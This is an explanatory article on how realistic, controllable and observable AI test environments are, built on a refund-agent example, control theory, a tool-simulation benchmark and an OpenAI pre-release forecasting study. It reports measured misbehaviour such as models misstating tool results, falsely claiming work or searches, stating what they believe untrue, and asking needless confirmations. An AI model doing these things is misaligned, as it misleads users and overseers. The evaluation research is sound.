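# Fidelity, controllability and observability of AI test environments

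## What do fidelity, controllability and observability mean for a test environment?

Developers usually test an AI system in a simulated or isolated environment before they release it. The environment might be a mock web shop, a copy of a company's database, or a language model simulating a customer. Evaluators, who run the test, hope to learn how the system will behave with real users. How much they can learn depends on the environment's fidelity, controllability and observability. Fidelity is how closely the environment matches actual use in the respects that matter to the evaluators' conclusion. Controllability is how far evaluators can set, vary and repeat the test conditions. Observability is how far they can find out what the system did and what effects followed.

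Applying these definitions requires four more terms. The *system under test* is the AI model together with the prompts, tools and software through which it acts. The *test environment* is everything this system interacts with during the test, whether simulated, copied or real. The *deployment setting* is the users, data, tools, permissions and conditions the system meets in actual use. The *deployment claim* is the statement about behaviour in actual use that the evaluators want the test to support. This claim has to be fairly specific, because evaluators can't tell from "the agent is safe" which differences between the test environment and the deployment setting are harmless.

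### A customer-service agent that can pay refunds

Suppose an online shop wants a language model agent to answer its customers. The agent can look up orders in a database and issue refunds through a payment tool. Before launch, the shop wants evidence that the agent pays an unjustified refund in fewer than 3 in 1,000 conversations. A refund is unjustified if it violates the shop's refund policy, given what actually happened to the order.

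The system under test is the model, its instructions, and the code that turns its output into a database query or a payment call. The test environment includes whatever responds to those queries and calls, and whoever plays the customer. The payment tool belongs partly to each, since the function the agent calls is part of the system under test and the ledger behind it is part of the environment. In deployment, real customers write in, orders change during the conversation, and payments transfer real money.

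For this claim, fidelity depends on whether the pretend customers lie, insist and change their stories about as often as real ones do. It also depends on whether the order records contain messy cases, such as a split shipment or a delivery scan for a parcel that went to a neighbour, and whether the payment tool fails in the ways the real one does. The look of the chat window hardly matters here, though it would matter a great deal if the claim were about how quickly customers find the refund button.

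Evaluators with good control over a test environment can mark an order as delivered, have the customer insist that it never came, and run that conversation fifty times. They can then change only the value of the order. They can also make the payment tool time out just after the money has left, a failure they would have to wait for in real use. This differs from control over the AI system itself, which is what people who work on AI safety often mean by "control": the ability to steer or stop a system. Evaluators can have a highly controllable environment and still be unable to steer or stop the agent inside it.

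Observability matters because an agent may write "your refund is on its way" without having called the payment tool, or after calling it twice. Evaluators can't tell these cases apart from the messages alone, so they need to read the payment ledger. Even the ledger doesn't show whether the refund was justified, which depends on the true history of the order. Evaluators know that history in a simulated shop because they wrote it, but in a live shop they may never find out whether the parcel arrived.

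### Where the words come from

Controllability and observability began as mathematical terms. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), the engineer Rudolf Kalman set out to find which intrinsic properties of a machine determine whether it can be controlled. In his terms, a machine's inputs are the quantities an operator can change, and its outputs are the quantities an operator can measure. Its state is the smallest collection of numbers needed at one moment to predict its later behavior. Kalman called a state controllable if some input brings it to zero in a finite time. Gilbert (1963) quotes the definition in a broader form, in which some control action can take the system from any initial state to any desired one. *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, a review article, describes observability as the possibility of inferring a system's initial state by monitoring its outputs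 over time.

For a linear system with constant coefficients, both properties reduce to a calculation. Let x be the state (n numbers), u the inputs and y the outputs, with

dx/dt = Fx + Gu

y = Hx

The rank of a matrix is the number of its columns that are independent of one another. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, gives expressions from which two conditions follow:

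completely controllable: rank [G, FG, …, Fⁿ⁻¹G] = n

completely observable: rank [H′, F′H′, …, (F′)ⁿ⁻¹H′] = n

The prime marks a transposed matrix, with rows and columns swapped. Later texts, such as *Categories in control* (2016), write A, B and C for F, G and H. The columns of G are the directions in which the input immediately pushes the state, and the columns of FG are the directions in which the system's own motion then carries that push. If all the columns in the first condition together span n dimensions, the input can reach every part of the state. The second condition tests in the same way whether the whole state can be determined from the outputs.

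One of Kalman's examples of failure has two identical components in parallel. A plumbing equivalent is two identical tanks that drain in proportion to their levels, with one valve that feeds both equally and one gauge that shows only the total. Here n is 2, but the controllability and observability matrices each have rank 1. The valve cannot affect the difference between the two levels, and the gauge reads the same for levels of 1 and 3 as for 2 and 2.

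The 1963 paper also contains the result that matters most for testing. Kalman proved that a linear system's input-output record identifies the part of the system that is both controllable and observable, but leaves the rest almost entirely undetermined.

People who test circuits and software use "controllability" and "observability" more loosely. To detect that a wire inside a chip is stuck at 0, a tester must apply inputs that should drive it to 1 (controllability) and get the wrong value through to a pin where an instrument can read it (observability). In software, controllability is whether the tester can put a component into the state the test needs, and observability is whether the tester can see the intermediate and final results. Both properties are matters of degree, and designers can raise them by adding access points to a chip or logging to a program. The tester also needs a way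 to decide whether a result is right. A standard example is the picture puzzle that keeps bots off websites, which nobody can test automatically until someone has stored what each picture shows. For the refund agent, the tester can check results against the true order history.

The concept of fidelity comes from a different field, modelling and simulation. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), a preprint from Fujitsu Research of Europe, draws on that field's older distinction between verification and validation. Verification checks whether a program correctly solves the model that its makers specified. Validation checks whether the model represents the real thing well enough for an intended use. The intended use matters because a coarse simulation may be good enough for weeding out bad algorithms but useless for certifying a car. For example, the driving simulator CARLA lets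 researchers repeat a traffic scenario under chosen conditions and compare two driving programs. According to the paper, this is useful evidence for the comparison but insufficient evidence of road safety. A simulator can also be realistic in one respect but not another, as when a robot simulator looks photorealistic but gets wrong what happens when a gripper touches a cup.

### What carries over to AI tests

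No rank test exists for an AI test environment. Kalman's conditions need a list of state variables and the matrices that govern them, and he noted in 1960 that only fragmentary results were available for random or non-linear systems. Mathematicians have since found tests for many non-linear systems, but these also require known equations. For the refund agent, nobody can write down equations that cover the conversation so far, the randomness in the model's choice of words, the customer's next move and the contents of the database. Evaluators therefore cannot compute a number that shows they can produce every relevant condition. They have to list the conditions and effects that bear on the claim and check them one at a time, and the list may be incomplete.

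The shop also lacks the linear theory's symmetry between controllability and observability. In that theory, every theorem about controllability yields one about observability if one transposes the matrices and reverses the direction of time. In the shop, a better ledger does not help anyone script a more devious customer.

Kalman's point about the limits of input and output records carries over to test environments by analogy, though his proof does not. If evaluators cannot bring about the condition that triggers a failure, or if their records do not capture the failure, it will be missing from the results. For example, they may be able to force a payment timeout but have no record of the double payment that follows. Or they may see in the logs that the model's supplier switched versions halfway through the test but have had no way to prevent it.

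### Eight parts of a sandbox

Singh and colleagues include the three properties in a larger scheme. They define a "sandbox" as a bounded, instrumented test environment with explicit controls and records, and list fifteen dimensions for judging the evidence it yields. Controllability and observability are two of them. Four others concern resemblance, covering the match in sensing and in the represented world, timing, network behaviour, and the behaviour of actuators and physical plant. Evidence that results carried over to real use is a separate dimension. Reproducibility is also separate, though the definition of controllability given above includes it because evaluators who cannot repeat a condition have only partly controlled it. The remaining seven are containment, scenario portability, integration of production hardware and software, attack and fault injection, scalability, openness,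 and governance records. A claim need not involve all fifteen. For example, claims about the refund agent do not need the actuator dimension because the agent moves no machinery. A grading rule caps each claim at the level of the weakest dimension it needs.

The apparatus itself they write as S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R).

| Letter | Meaning | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| U | System under test | The model, its refund instructions, the code that queries orders and calls the payment tool |
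| E | Environment | Order records, simulated customers, a stand-in for the payment processor |
| B | Boundary, technical and organisational | Test-only credentials, no route to the real bank, rules on whose order data the test may use |
| C | Controllable variables | Order status and value, the customer's story and persistence, random seeds, payment timeouts |
| M | Monitoring and measurement | Logs of tool calls, the ledger, the true order history |
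| I | Interventions | A database reset between conversations, a ceiling on refunds, a stop switch |
| A | Artifacts kept as evidence | Scenario files, model and prompt versions, transcripts, ledger snapshots |
| R | Residual risk | A real payment goes out, customer data leaks, or a good result fails to hold with real customers |

Some of these distinctions are easy to lose in practice. The artifacts in A inherit the limits of B, C, M and I, so a later report cannot recover the ledger if nobody recorded it during the run. C contains what the evaluators can vary, which may be far more than they did vary. A shop could generate ten thousand conversations that all turn out to be polite complaints about late parcels. The paper lists this pattern, many scenarios from a weak generator, as the typical controllability failure. Interventions can also hide errors. If the test environment blocks every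 refund above 100 euros and the released agent has no such limit, the test cannot reveal a wrong refund of 400 euros. If the released agent has the same limit, that limit belongs in U.

The paper expresses a result from such an apparatus as a claim that, within the sandbox and under stated assumptions, interventions and measurements, the system has some property over a set of scenarios, with a stated uncertainty. Such a result supports a claim about deployment but does not prove it. The paper warns that when an assumption is left unstated, readers tend to supply the most favourable one, for instance that the test scenarios cover everything customers do. Environments built for tool-using agents typically leave out real consequences, identity, authorisation and privacy, which are a good part of a refund agent's job.

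### Why only fidelity measures resemblance

In the tuple, controllability corresponds to C and observability to M. Fidelity has no element of its own because it is a comparison between what is inside the sandbox, mainly E, and a deployment setting outside it. Evaluators can judge controllability and observability without knowing anything about the real shop.

A test environment can therefore be strong in some of these properties and weak in others. A toy shop with three orders and two scripted customers gives its evaluators full control and a complete record of what happened, but it does not resemble a real business. A live trial with a few hundred real customers is as faithful as a test can be, at least for those customers in those weeks, but the evaluators cannot introduce a fraudster when they want one and may not learn which complaints were honest. Singh and colleagues describe a similar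 split in robotics, where a simulator with sophisticated physics and weak instrumentation supports some claims about motion but is poor for working out why a robot failed.

High fidelity does not make up for a lack of control. Suppose the real payment tool times out in 2% of conversations, and in one out of five timeouts the agent tries again and pays twice. The second payment is unjustified, so this fault alone produces 4 bad refunds per 1,000 conversations, which makes the shop's claim false. Evaluators with a perfect copy of the shop but no way to trigger a timeout have to wait for one. In 500 conversations, they can expect about ten timeouts and two double payments. But in roughly four out of ten such tests, they will see at most one double payment, a measured rate of no more than 2 per 1,000, and the agent will appear to meet the claim.

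Evaluators who can force a timeout in all 500 conversations will see about 100 double payments, which gives them a fairly precise estimate of how often the agent pays twice after a timeout. To estimate the rate in deployment, they must multiply by the 2% timeout rate, which has to come from the deployment setting, so control does not replace fidelity either. Both versions of the test fail if evaluators keep only the agent's messages. The agent sends one confirmation whether it has paid once or twice, so the measured rate stays at zero whether they run 500 conversations or 500,000.

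## How is the fidelity of a test environment measured?

To measure fidelity, evaluators list the features of real use that matter for their claim about deployment, then compare the test with real use on each one. A single overall score would not help much, because it could be high even if the test differed from real use in one important way, such as having a payment tool that never times out.

### What has to match

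Engineers who test machines compare the test environment with real conditions one channel at a time, where a channel is a route by which a system and its surroundings affect each other. Singh and colleagues describe a comparison for each of the four kinds of resemblance in their scheme. For sensing, engineers compare simulated camera and radar signals, and the behaviour of simulated traffic, with calibrated measurements from a laboratory or the field. For timing, they compare delays and count missed deadlines, since a simulator that advances in fixed steps can hide a controller's late reactions. For the network, they compare traffic records and check whether a lost message has the same effect on the machine. For mechanical response, they send the same command to a real and a simulated actuator (the part that moves something) and compare the movements, including those near the actuator's limits.

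Singh and colleagues also graded families of test environments against the deployment claims typical of their fields. No family received the top grade for sensing, mechanical response, or evidence that its results carried over to real use.

The same approach works for software agents, though the channels are different. For the refund agent they might look like this:

| Channel | What evaluators can compare | A mismatch that could change the refund result |
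|---|---|---|
| Requests | Topics, length and wording of incoming messages | Nobody in the test asks about two orders at once |
| Users | How people react to the agent's answers | Simulated customers give up after one refusal |
| Tool responses | Replies, errors and changes to stored data after the same call | The payment tool never times out |
| Stored data | Gaps, duplicates and contradictions in the records | Every test order has exactly one parcel |
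| Permissions | Which calls succeed, fail or need approval | The test account can refund any amount |
| Delays | Time between a call and its reply, and between messages | Payments always settle before the customer writes again |

If the shop also wants to claim that the agent never reveals one customer's address to another, permissions and stored data matter a great deal, while payment timeouts hardly matter. The shop then has to assess fidelity again, even though the test environment has not changed.

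### From recorded logs to live systems

Evaluators can build each channel in several ways, some much closer to real use than others. The easiest source of realism is a log of past conversations, which contains real customers' messages, including their typing errors and lies. Evaluators can replay a conversation up to some point and have the new agent write the next message. But a log contains only what happened after the old agent's actions. If the old agent asked for a photo of the damaged parcel and the new one checks the courier's delivery scan instead, the log contains no courier response for the new agent to read.

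Simulated tools stand in for real software. Some are ordinary programs, such as a mock payment service with a small ledger. They behave consistently, but only in the situations their programmers anticipated. A *tool simulator*, often a language model, instead generates a response to imitate the real software's. It can respond to calls that nobody anticipated, but its responses may be wrong.

For more realism, evaluators can run the real software in a container, an isolated package that holds a program and the files it needs. The shop's own refund code can then work on a copy of its database. The bank and the courier still need stand-ins, and the database copy immediately starts to go out of date. The most realistic option is to test on the live system, perhaps with a small group of customers or a low limit on refunds. The tools and data are then real, apart from whatever the limits change.

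These options can't be ranked simply from least to most realistic, because a replayed log has more realistic requests than a container with invented customers, but the container has more realistic tools. Singh and colleagues describe a similar range for physical systems, from fixed datasets to simulation, deployed software in a simulated world, real hardware connected to a simulated plant, and supervised field trials. Each stage removes an assumption, but the earlier stages remain useful. Engineers cannot use a field trial to reconstruct a software fault that nobody logged, or a simulation to find out how fast a hardware relay responds.

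The choice of environment probably affects how safe an agent appears. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 benchmarks and concluded that environment fidelity systematically shapes the benchmarks' safety results. They also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). W was 0.10, which is no evidence of agreement. However, the benchmarks differ in the risks they cover and in how they score, so fidelity alone may not explain the disagreement.

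One rough check on a tool simulator is whether the failures it produces could happen with real tools. ToolEmu is a 2024 test environment in which a language model simulates the tools. According to Li and colleagues, its developers identified a set of failures and validated 68.8% of them as real-world risks. This check can expose false alarms but not failures that the simulator never triggered.

### Comparing responses

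The most direct way to measure fidelity is to make the same call to the real tool and the simulated one and compare the responses. When responses vary at random, evaluators compare statistics instead, such as the share of payments that time out or the share of orders with split shipments. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys quality checks for the environments used with language model agents and finds established frameworks for correctness, but too little work on fidelity.

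*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measures how well language models can simulate software tools. The benchmark contains 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments, such as a fund management system and a mobile login service. For each call, the model receives the call itself, the tool's code and all the data stored before the call. It has to predict the tool's reply and list every change to the stored data. The researchers ran the real code to get the correct answers, then scored replies and stored data separately, counting only exact matches.

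The test covered seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They got the stored data right 99% to 100% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. On calls with five changes, no model scored above 4%. Letting the models reason before answering barely helped, as they still scored only 19% to 25% on calls that changed data. Newer models may do better.

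In some of the errors, the models seem to have followed common sense instead of the code. One call submitted three valid wildlife sightings. Three models rejected them for impossible latitudes, although one of the latitudes they called impossible was 38.75 degrees. Another model rejected them as duplicates entered within a minute of each other, although their timestamps were more than eleven days apart. In another case, the stored data showed a task as "in progress", but a model refused to complete it, saying it was "already completed".

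The replies were often much more accurate than the stored data. On calls with five changes, the model GLM-5 got 90% of the replies right but only 2% of the stored data. For four of the seven models, at least half of the wrong updates on calls with three or more changes came with a fully correct reply. In the refund shop, the agent would read "refund completed" while the simulated ledger stayed empty. Evaluators who compare only replies would rate such a simulator highly.

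Exact matching can also make a simulator look worse than it is. One call checks a one-time login code and changes five fields, including a clock reading. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 was the only model to name all five fields, but its clock reading was about 34 seconds off, so its answer was marked wrong. That error hardly matters for a claim about whether the right person gets in, though it might for a claim about expired codes. Such time-dependent values appeared in only 23% to 28% of the failed predictions with three or more changes, so they cannot explain most of those failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched only 15% of the replies to failed calls, mainly because it left out the standard wrapper around the error message, but it got the stored data right every time.

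The number of changes is also not a reliable guide to difficulty. Liu and colleagues describe six models' answers for a call that made ten changes by blocking ten consecutive dates in a booking calendar, and all six were right. The ten entries follow one pattern, whereas each of the five fields in the login check has to be worked out separately.

These scores don't fully measure the fidelity of a whole test, for two reasons. First, EnvSimBench supplies the true stored data before every call, so a mistake on one call cannot affect the next, whereas in a simulated conversation a wrong ledger becomes the starting point for everything that follows. Second, the benchmark's reference programs are artificial, so somebody would still have to check that they behave like a real bank or login service.

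### How small errors add up

Even a tool simulator that rarely errs can produce misleading results over a long task. It is possible to calculate how misleading, at worst, using a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The *total variation distance* between distributions P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

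The sum runs over all individual outcomes x. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no possible outcome in common. Suppose the real payment tool times out on 2% of calls, the simulated one times out on 1%, and they are otherwise alike. The total variation distance between their responses is then 0.01.

Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened so far, the distribution of the test environment's next response is within a distance e of the real environment's. The two distributions then overlap in at least 1 − e of their probability, so we can jointly draw one response from each such that the two are identical with probability at least 1 − e.

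Imagine the same agent running in the test and in deployment side by side. Both runs start from the same point and use the same random draws for the agent's choice of words. As long as the two runs have been identical, the agent takes the same action in both, and the next responses are again identical with probability at least 1 − e. After H steps, the two runs are still identical with probability at least (1 − e)ᴴ. An outcome can occur in one run but not the other only if the runs have diverged. So for any outcome A,

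|P_test(A) − P_deployment(A)| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ

If an environment is off by at most 1% per response (e = 0.01), the probability of some outcome could shift by up to 18 percentage points in a 20-step task and up to 87 in a 200-step task.

This is an upper bound, and the true effect may be far smaller. The bound is reached if, for example, a simulated tool gives a peculiar error message on 1% of calls and the real tool never does. The chance of seeing that message at least once then differs by exactly the amount in the formula. But if the agent ignores the message, the rate of bad refunds does not change. Errors can also cancel out. Total variation also counts every difference, however trivial. If the simulated tool writes dates in another format, every response differs and the distance is 1, though the agent's decisions may be the same.

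The bound is too loose to support claims about rare failures. The shop's claim concerns a rate of 3 unjustified refunds per 1,000 conversations. To guarantee that the test environment shifts this rate by no more than 1 in 1,000 over 20 steps, e would have to be about 0.00005, or one response in 20,000. Even if a simulator matched the real tool on all 400 of 400 calls, the evaluators could not rule out an error rate 100 times higher than this.

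The derivation also depends on what counts as a response. If the outcome depends on the ledger, e has to cover changes to the ledger as well as the messages the agent sees. e also has to hold for any situation the agent might reach, but evaluators usually estimate it from recorded situations, and a new agent may reach situations that weren't recorded.

### Asking a judge to spot the simulation

A *discriminator test* measures whether a judge can tell simulated trajectories from real ones. A trajectory is the full sequence of messages, actions and responses in one run. The judge may be a person, a language model or a simple statistical program. Evaluators do not need to list the channels to compare beforehand, because the judge can use anything in the record, such as customers who never misspell a word or replies that always take exactly two seconds. The judge is separate from the system under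 test, so the result does not measure whether that system notices the test.

The judge's success puts a lower limit on the total variation distance. Let A be the set of trajectories that the judge labels as simulated. The true-positive rate is the share of simulated trajectories that fall in A, and the false-positive rate is the share of real ones that do. The difference between the two rates is P_sim(A) − P_real(A). Total variation is the largest difference of this kind over all possible sets, so

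true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(P_sim, P_real)

If a judge flags 80% of simulated trajectories and 10% of real ones, the distance is at least 0.70, give or take sampling error. If the judge flags 30% of each, the lower limit is 0, but the distance could still be larger because a better judge might distinguish simulated trajectories from real ones.

For example, suppose every order number in the simulated shop is divisible by seven. A judge reading the conversations is unlikely to notice, but a one-line program that checks the order number would flag all the simulated conversations and only about a seventh of the real ones. The distance is therefore at least 6/7, or about 0.86. A judge who missed the pattern would have missed a large difference, though a harmless one, because order numbers don't affect refunds. A discriminator test measures how visible the differences are to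 one judge, so evaluators have to work out separately whether the differences matter.

Many discriminator tests show the judge one real and one simulated trajectory and ask which is real. Call the total variation distance T and the judge's accuracy a. Two distributions at distance T share a common part with probability 1 − T. If the two trajectories are independent draws, both come from the common part with probability (1 − T)², and then the judge can only guess. At best the judge is right half the time in those cases and always right in the others, which gives

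a ≤ 1 − ½(1 − T)², and therefore T ≥ 1 − √(2 − 2a)

An accuracy of 50% again leaves T anywhere between 0 and 1.

### OpenAI's simulated coding tools

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) mostly forecasts how often new OpenAI models will misbehave in ChatGPT, but it also applies a discriminator test to a difficult case, OpenAI employees' use of the company's coding agent, Codex. Codex inspects code, edits files and sends network requests, and one trajectory can involve hundreds of tool calls. Rebuilding everything those calls depended on is often impractical, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

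The researchers therefore had a language model, GPT-5.4, play the tools. They used about 120,000 real Codex trajectories, sampled from those for which they had the complete state of the code. They gave the tool simulator four aids:

- **The original trajectory.** If the new model makes a call that the old one made, the simulator can return the same result. For a similar call it can adapt the old result. This also lets it reproduce failures such as a lost connection, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. The aid is less useful once the new model takes a very different path.
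- **The codebase from that moment, in a container.** This includes files that the programmer had not yet put under version control. The simulator can run any command that needs no network or other outside state, and return the real output.
- **A searchable database of past tool calls and responses.** These come from other conversations and show what a tool's responses typically look like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a network request would probably have returned, without changing anything.

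With these aids, the language model has to invent much less. The models in EnvSimBench failed on cases like a command that changes five files, but here the container makes the changes. The simulator still has to make up the effects of calls that would alter something outside the container, such as one that sends a message to a colleague.

To test the result, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the shared beginning of a trajectory and two versions of its last turn, in random order. One was the real turn, in which GPT-5.4 had used real tools, and the other was a turn in which the newer GPT-5.5 had used simulated ones. The judge had to pick the real turn. The *realism win rate* is the share of comparisons in which it picked the simulated turn instead. This rate rose from 11.6% without the aids to 49.5% with all four, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid the researchers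 tested seemed to help on its own, and the gains seemed to add up.

A win rate of 11.6% means that the judge was right 88.4% of the time. By the formula above, the real and simulated turns were at least 0.52 apart in total variation, averaged over the conversations. At a win rate of 49.5%, this lower limit is practically zero. This improvement shows that a tool simulator can remove the differences that this judge could see.

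The judge did no better than chance at telling simulated turns from real ones, but this doesn't show that the simulated tools matched the real ones. GPT-5.4 produced every real turn and GPT-5.5 every simulated turn, so each pair differed in the model as well as the tools. Either the two models work in almost the same way, at least over a single turn, or the judge missed differences that were there. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because the simulator had been tuned against this type of judge. Over eight rounds, AI agents alternately rewrote the simulator's instructions to fool the judge and the judge's instructions to catch the simulator. A programmer who knew the codebase might notice differences that both the judge and these agents missed.

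### Running the same agent in both settings

To measure fidelity, evaluators can run the same agent on the same tasks in the test environment and in deployment, then compare the outcomes. They don't have to decide which differences between the environments matter, because a difference in date format, for example, affects the result only if it changes what the agent does.

According to Singh and colleagues, researchers test the fidelity of SIMPLER, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, by running several control programs on matching real and simulated tasks and checking whether the programs rank in the same order on both. The ranking can be correct even if the simulated success rates are wrong. If two programs succeed 80% and 60% of the time on a real robot but 50% and 30% in simulation, a developer can use the simulator to choose between them, but not to predict how often either will fail.

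Williams and colleagues used a paired comparison to find the source of their forecasting errors in ChatGPT. They took the openings of people's real conversations with GPT-5.4 and had GPT-5.4 answer them again in the test environment. Because the model and the conversations were the same in both settings, any difference in the rate of misbehaviour, apart from chance, had to come from the way the test generated responses. To measure the effect of outdated conversations separately, they repeated the exercise with openings from the time of an earlier model, GPT-5.2. Most of the largest errors came from the test environment. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated responses in the test and the software in real use. They have since fixed that difference, which could have caused errors even if the customers and tools in the test were realistic.

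The researchers made the same kind of comparison for Codex. When GPT-5.4 worked with simulated tools, it showed several kinds of misbehaviour at rates similar to those in real use. This is better evidence for a claim about misbehaviour than the 49.5% win rate, because it compares the same model in both settings and measures the misbehaviour itself.

Paired runs require a deployed system, so before a launch evaluators have to use an earlier model and assume that the environment will be equally realistic for the new one. That assumption may be wrong if the new model uses tools in ways the old one never did. Comparing the rates of rare failures also requires many runs. If the true rate of unjustified refunds were 3 in 1,000 and the test environment produced 2 in 1,000, the shop would need roughly 39,000 conversations in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual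 5% significance level.

Matching totals can also be a coincidence. Suppose that in the test, 2 refunds per 1,000 are unjustified because of payment timeouts and 1 because a customer lied, while in deployment 1 is due to timeouts and 2 to lies. The total is 3 in both settings, so the environment appears accurate. If the shop then fixes the timeout problem, the rate falls to 1 in the test but only to 2 with real customers. Evaluators can detect this mismatch by comparing the two settings cause by cause, if their records show why each unjustified refund was made.

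## How well do results from test environments predict behaviour in deployment?

Paired runs measure *transfer*, the agreement between results in the test environment and results in deployment. Evaluators seldom check it. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 safety benchmarks and found none whose developers had validated the results against records of real incidents.

### Forecasting misbehaviour in ChatGPT

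OpenAI can check its own forecasts because it has both the unreleased model and the *production traffic*, meaning the real interactions users have with a released system. The method that Williams and colleagues used has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, in an environment as close to the real ChatGPT as possible.
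3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add any to the list.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind, then have a language model grade the replies. The share of replies that show a misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, drawn from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). The researchers made forecasts for the last three releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, ranging from harassment to false claims of having finished work. The study excluded business accounts, developers' traffic, conversations with attached files and users who had opted out of data use, so the results may not hold in those cases.

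The simplest forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared the simulated deployment with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which use real conversations that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulated deployment predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

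These percentages stand for 12 and 7 cases out of 13. All 13 concern disallowed content, such as hate speech or help with violence, because OpenAI has no Challenging Prompts for the other categories. Three of the cases are about extremism, where Challenging Prompts gave no prediction because the measured failure rate was zero for every model. Without those three, the simulated deployment leads only narrowly, with 9 correct out of 10 against 7. On the wider set of misbehaviours, it still got 84% of the large changes right.

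The forecast rates also tracked the real ones, with a correlation of 0.91 between their logarithms over 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models). On a logarithmic scale, forecasting 10 when the real rate is 20 counts as the same error as forecasting 100 when it is 200, so common misbehaviours don't dominate the correlation.

However, a high correlation is easy to get here because some misbehaviours are a hundred times more common than others, and these differences mostly persist from one model to the next. Calculated from the rates the paper lists for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulated deployment and about 0.87 if GPT-5.2's rates are simply reused as the prediction.

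### Against the assumption that nothing changes

Williams and colleagues had registered in advance the hypothesis that their forecasts would be more accurate than the assumption that every rate stays the same. The GPT-5.4 results gave it no support. A few of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies, show why:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
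|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Stating as fact what the model's own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the top two rows, the forecast predicted a large change that the old rate did not reflect. In the bottom two, the old rate was much closer to the truth. Overall, the forecast was more accurate than the old rate in 11 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This is expected, because the old rate is nearly correct when little changes, while the forecast still has some error.

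The registered test did not count wins. It used a score for each category, where p is the forecast rate, N the number of graded replies and K the number that showed the misbehaviour:

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better because it means the forecast gave a higher probability to what happened. On average, the forecasts scored slightly worse than the old rates (one-sided p = 0.66). Common misbehaviours dominate this average, so the result depends on very few categories. Without the fourth row of the table, the forecasts score better than the old rates on average, but if the first row is dropped as well, they score worse again. The test therefore gives no good reason to believe that the method beats "no change" overall, but it isn't strong evidence of the opposite.

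The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the test environment more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The second set was therefore blind, but not made strictly before deployment. The researchers later found that they had copied GPT-5.2's rate in the fourth row as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the "no change" assumption look worse than it was. The hypothesis failed in all three versions of the analysis.

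The forecast rates were more accurate than those from Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they had to correct an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

### A 21-fold miss

The largest error for GPT-5.4 is in the last row of the table, where the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

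The researchers' paired runs separate errors caused by the test environment from errors caused by changes in what users ask. For each misbehaviour, they have three rates for GPT-5.4:

- F, the forecast, from the openings of conversations with GPT-5.2
- S, the test result from the openings of conversations with GPT-5.4
- R, the rate in real use

The forecast error then splits into two parts:

log(F/R) = log(F/S) + log(S/R)

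Here F/S measures the effect of shifting requests, and S/R measures the effect of the environment. These effects can cancel out. If the environment halves the rate of some misbehaviour and the older conversations double it, the forecast is exactly right by accident.

Like most of the largest errors, the 21-fold miss came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because developers can repair a test environment but can't control how users' requests change. However, the 2.5-fold figure reflects only the shift in requests between two models released a few months apart, and a new tool or a new kind of customer could change requests much more. Rates also drift while the same model is in use, and for the typical category this drift was larger than the change from one model to the next. The researchers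 suggest using only the latest conversations, although some of the drift may be due to changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT's instructions during these periods.

The browser trick first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automatic search of GPT-5.1's simulated replies would have found it before release. So the method can reveal that a misbehaviour exists but still greatly misestimate how common it is in a later model. The GPT-5.4 check for new kinds of misbehaviour found none in about 700,000 real conversations, but this rules out only those that occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, and only if the search catches every kind that turns up at least ten times. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of that size.

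### Forecasts from public conversations

Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, because outside auditors have no access to OpenAI's traffic and a company launching its first agent has no traffic of its own. WildChat's users had agreed to have their conversations published in exchange for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

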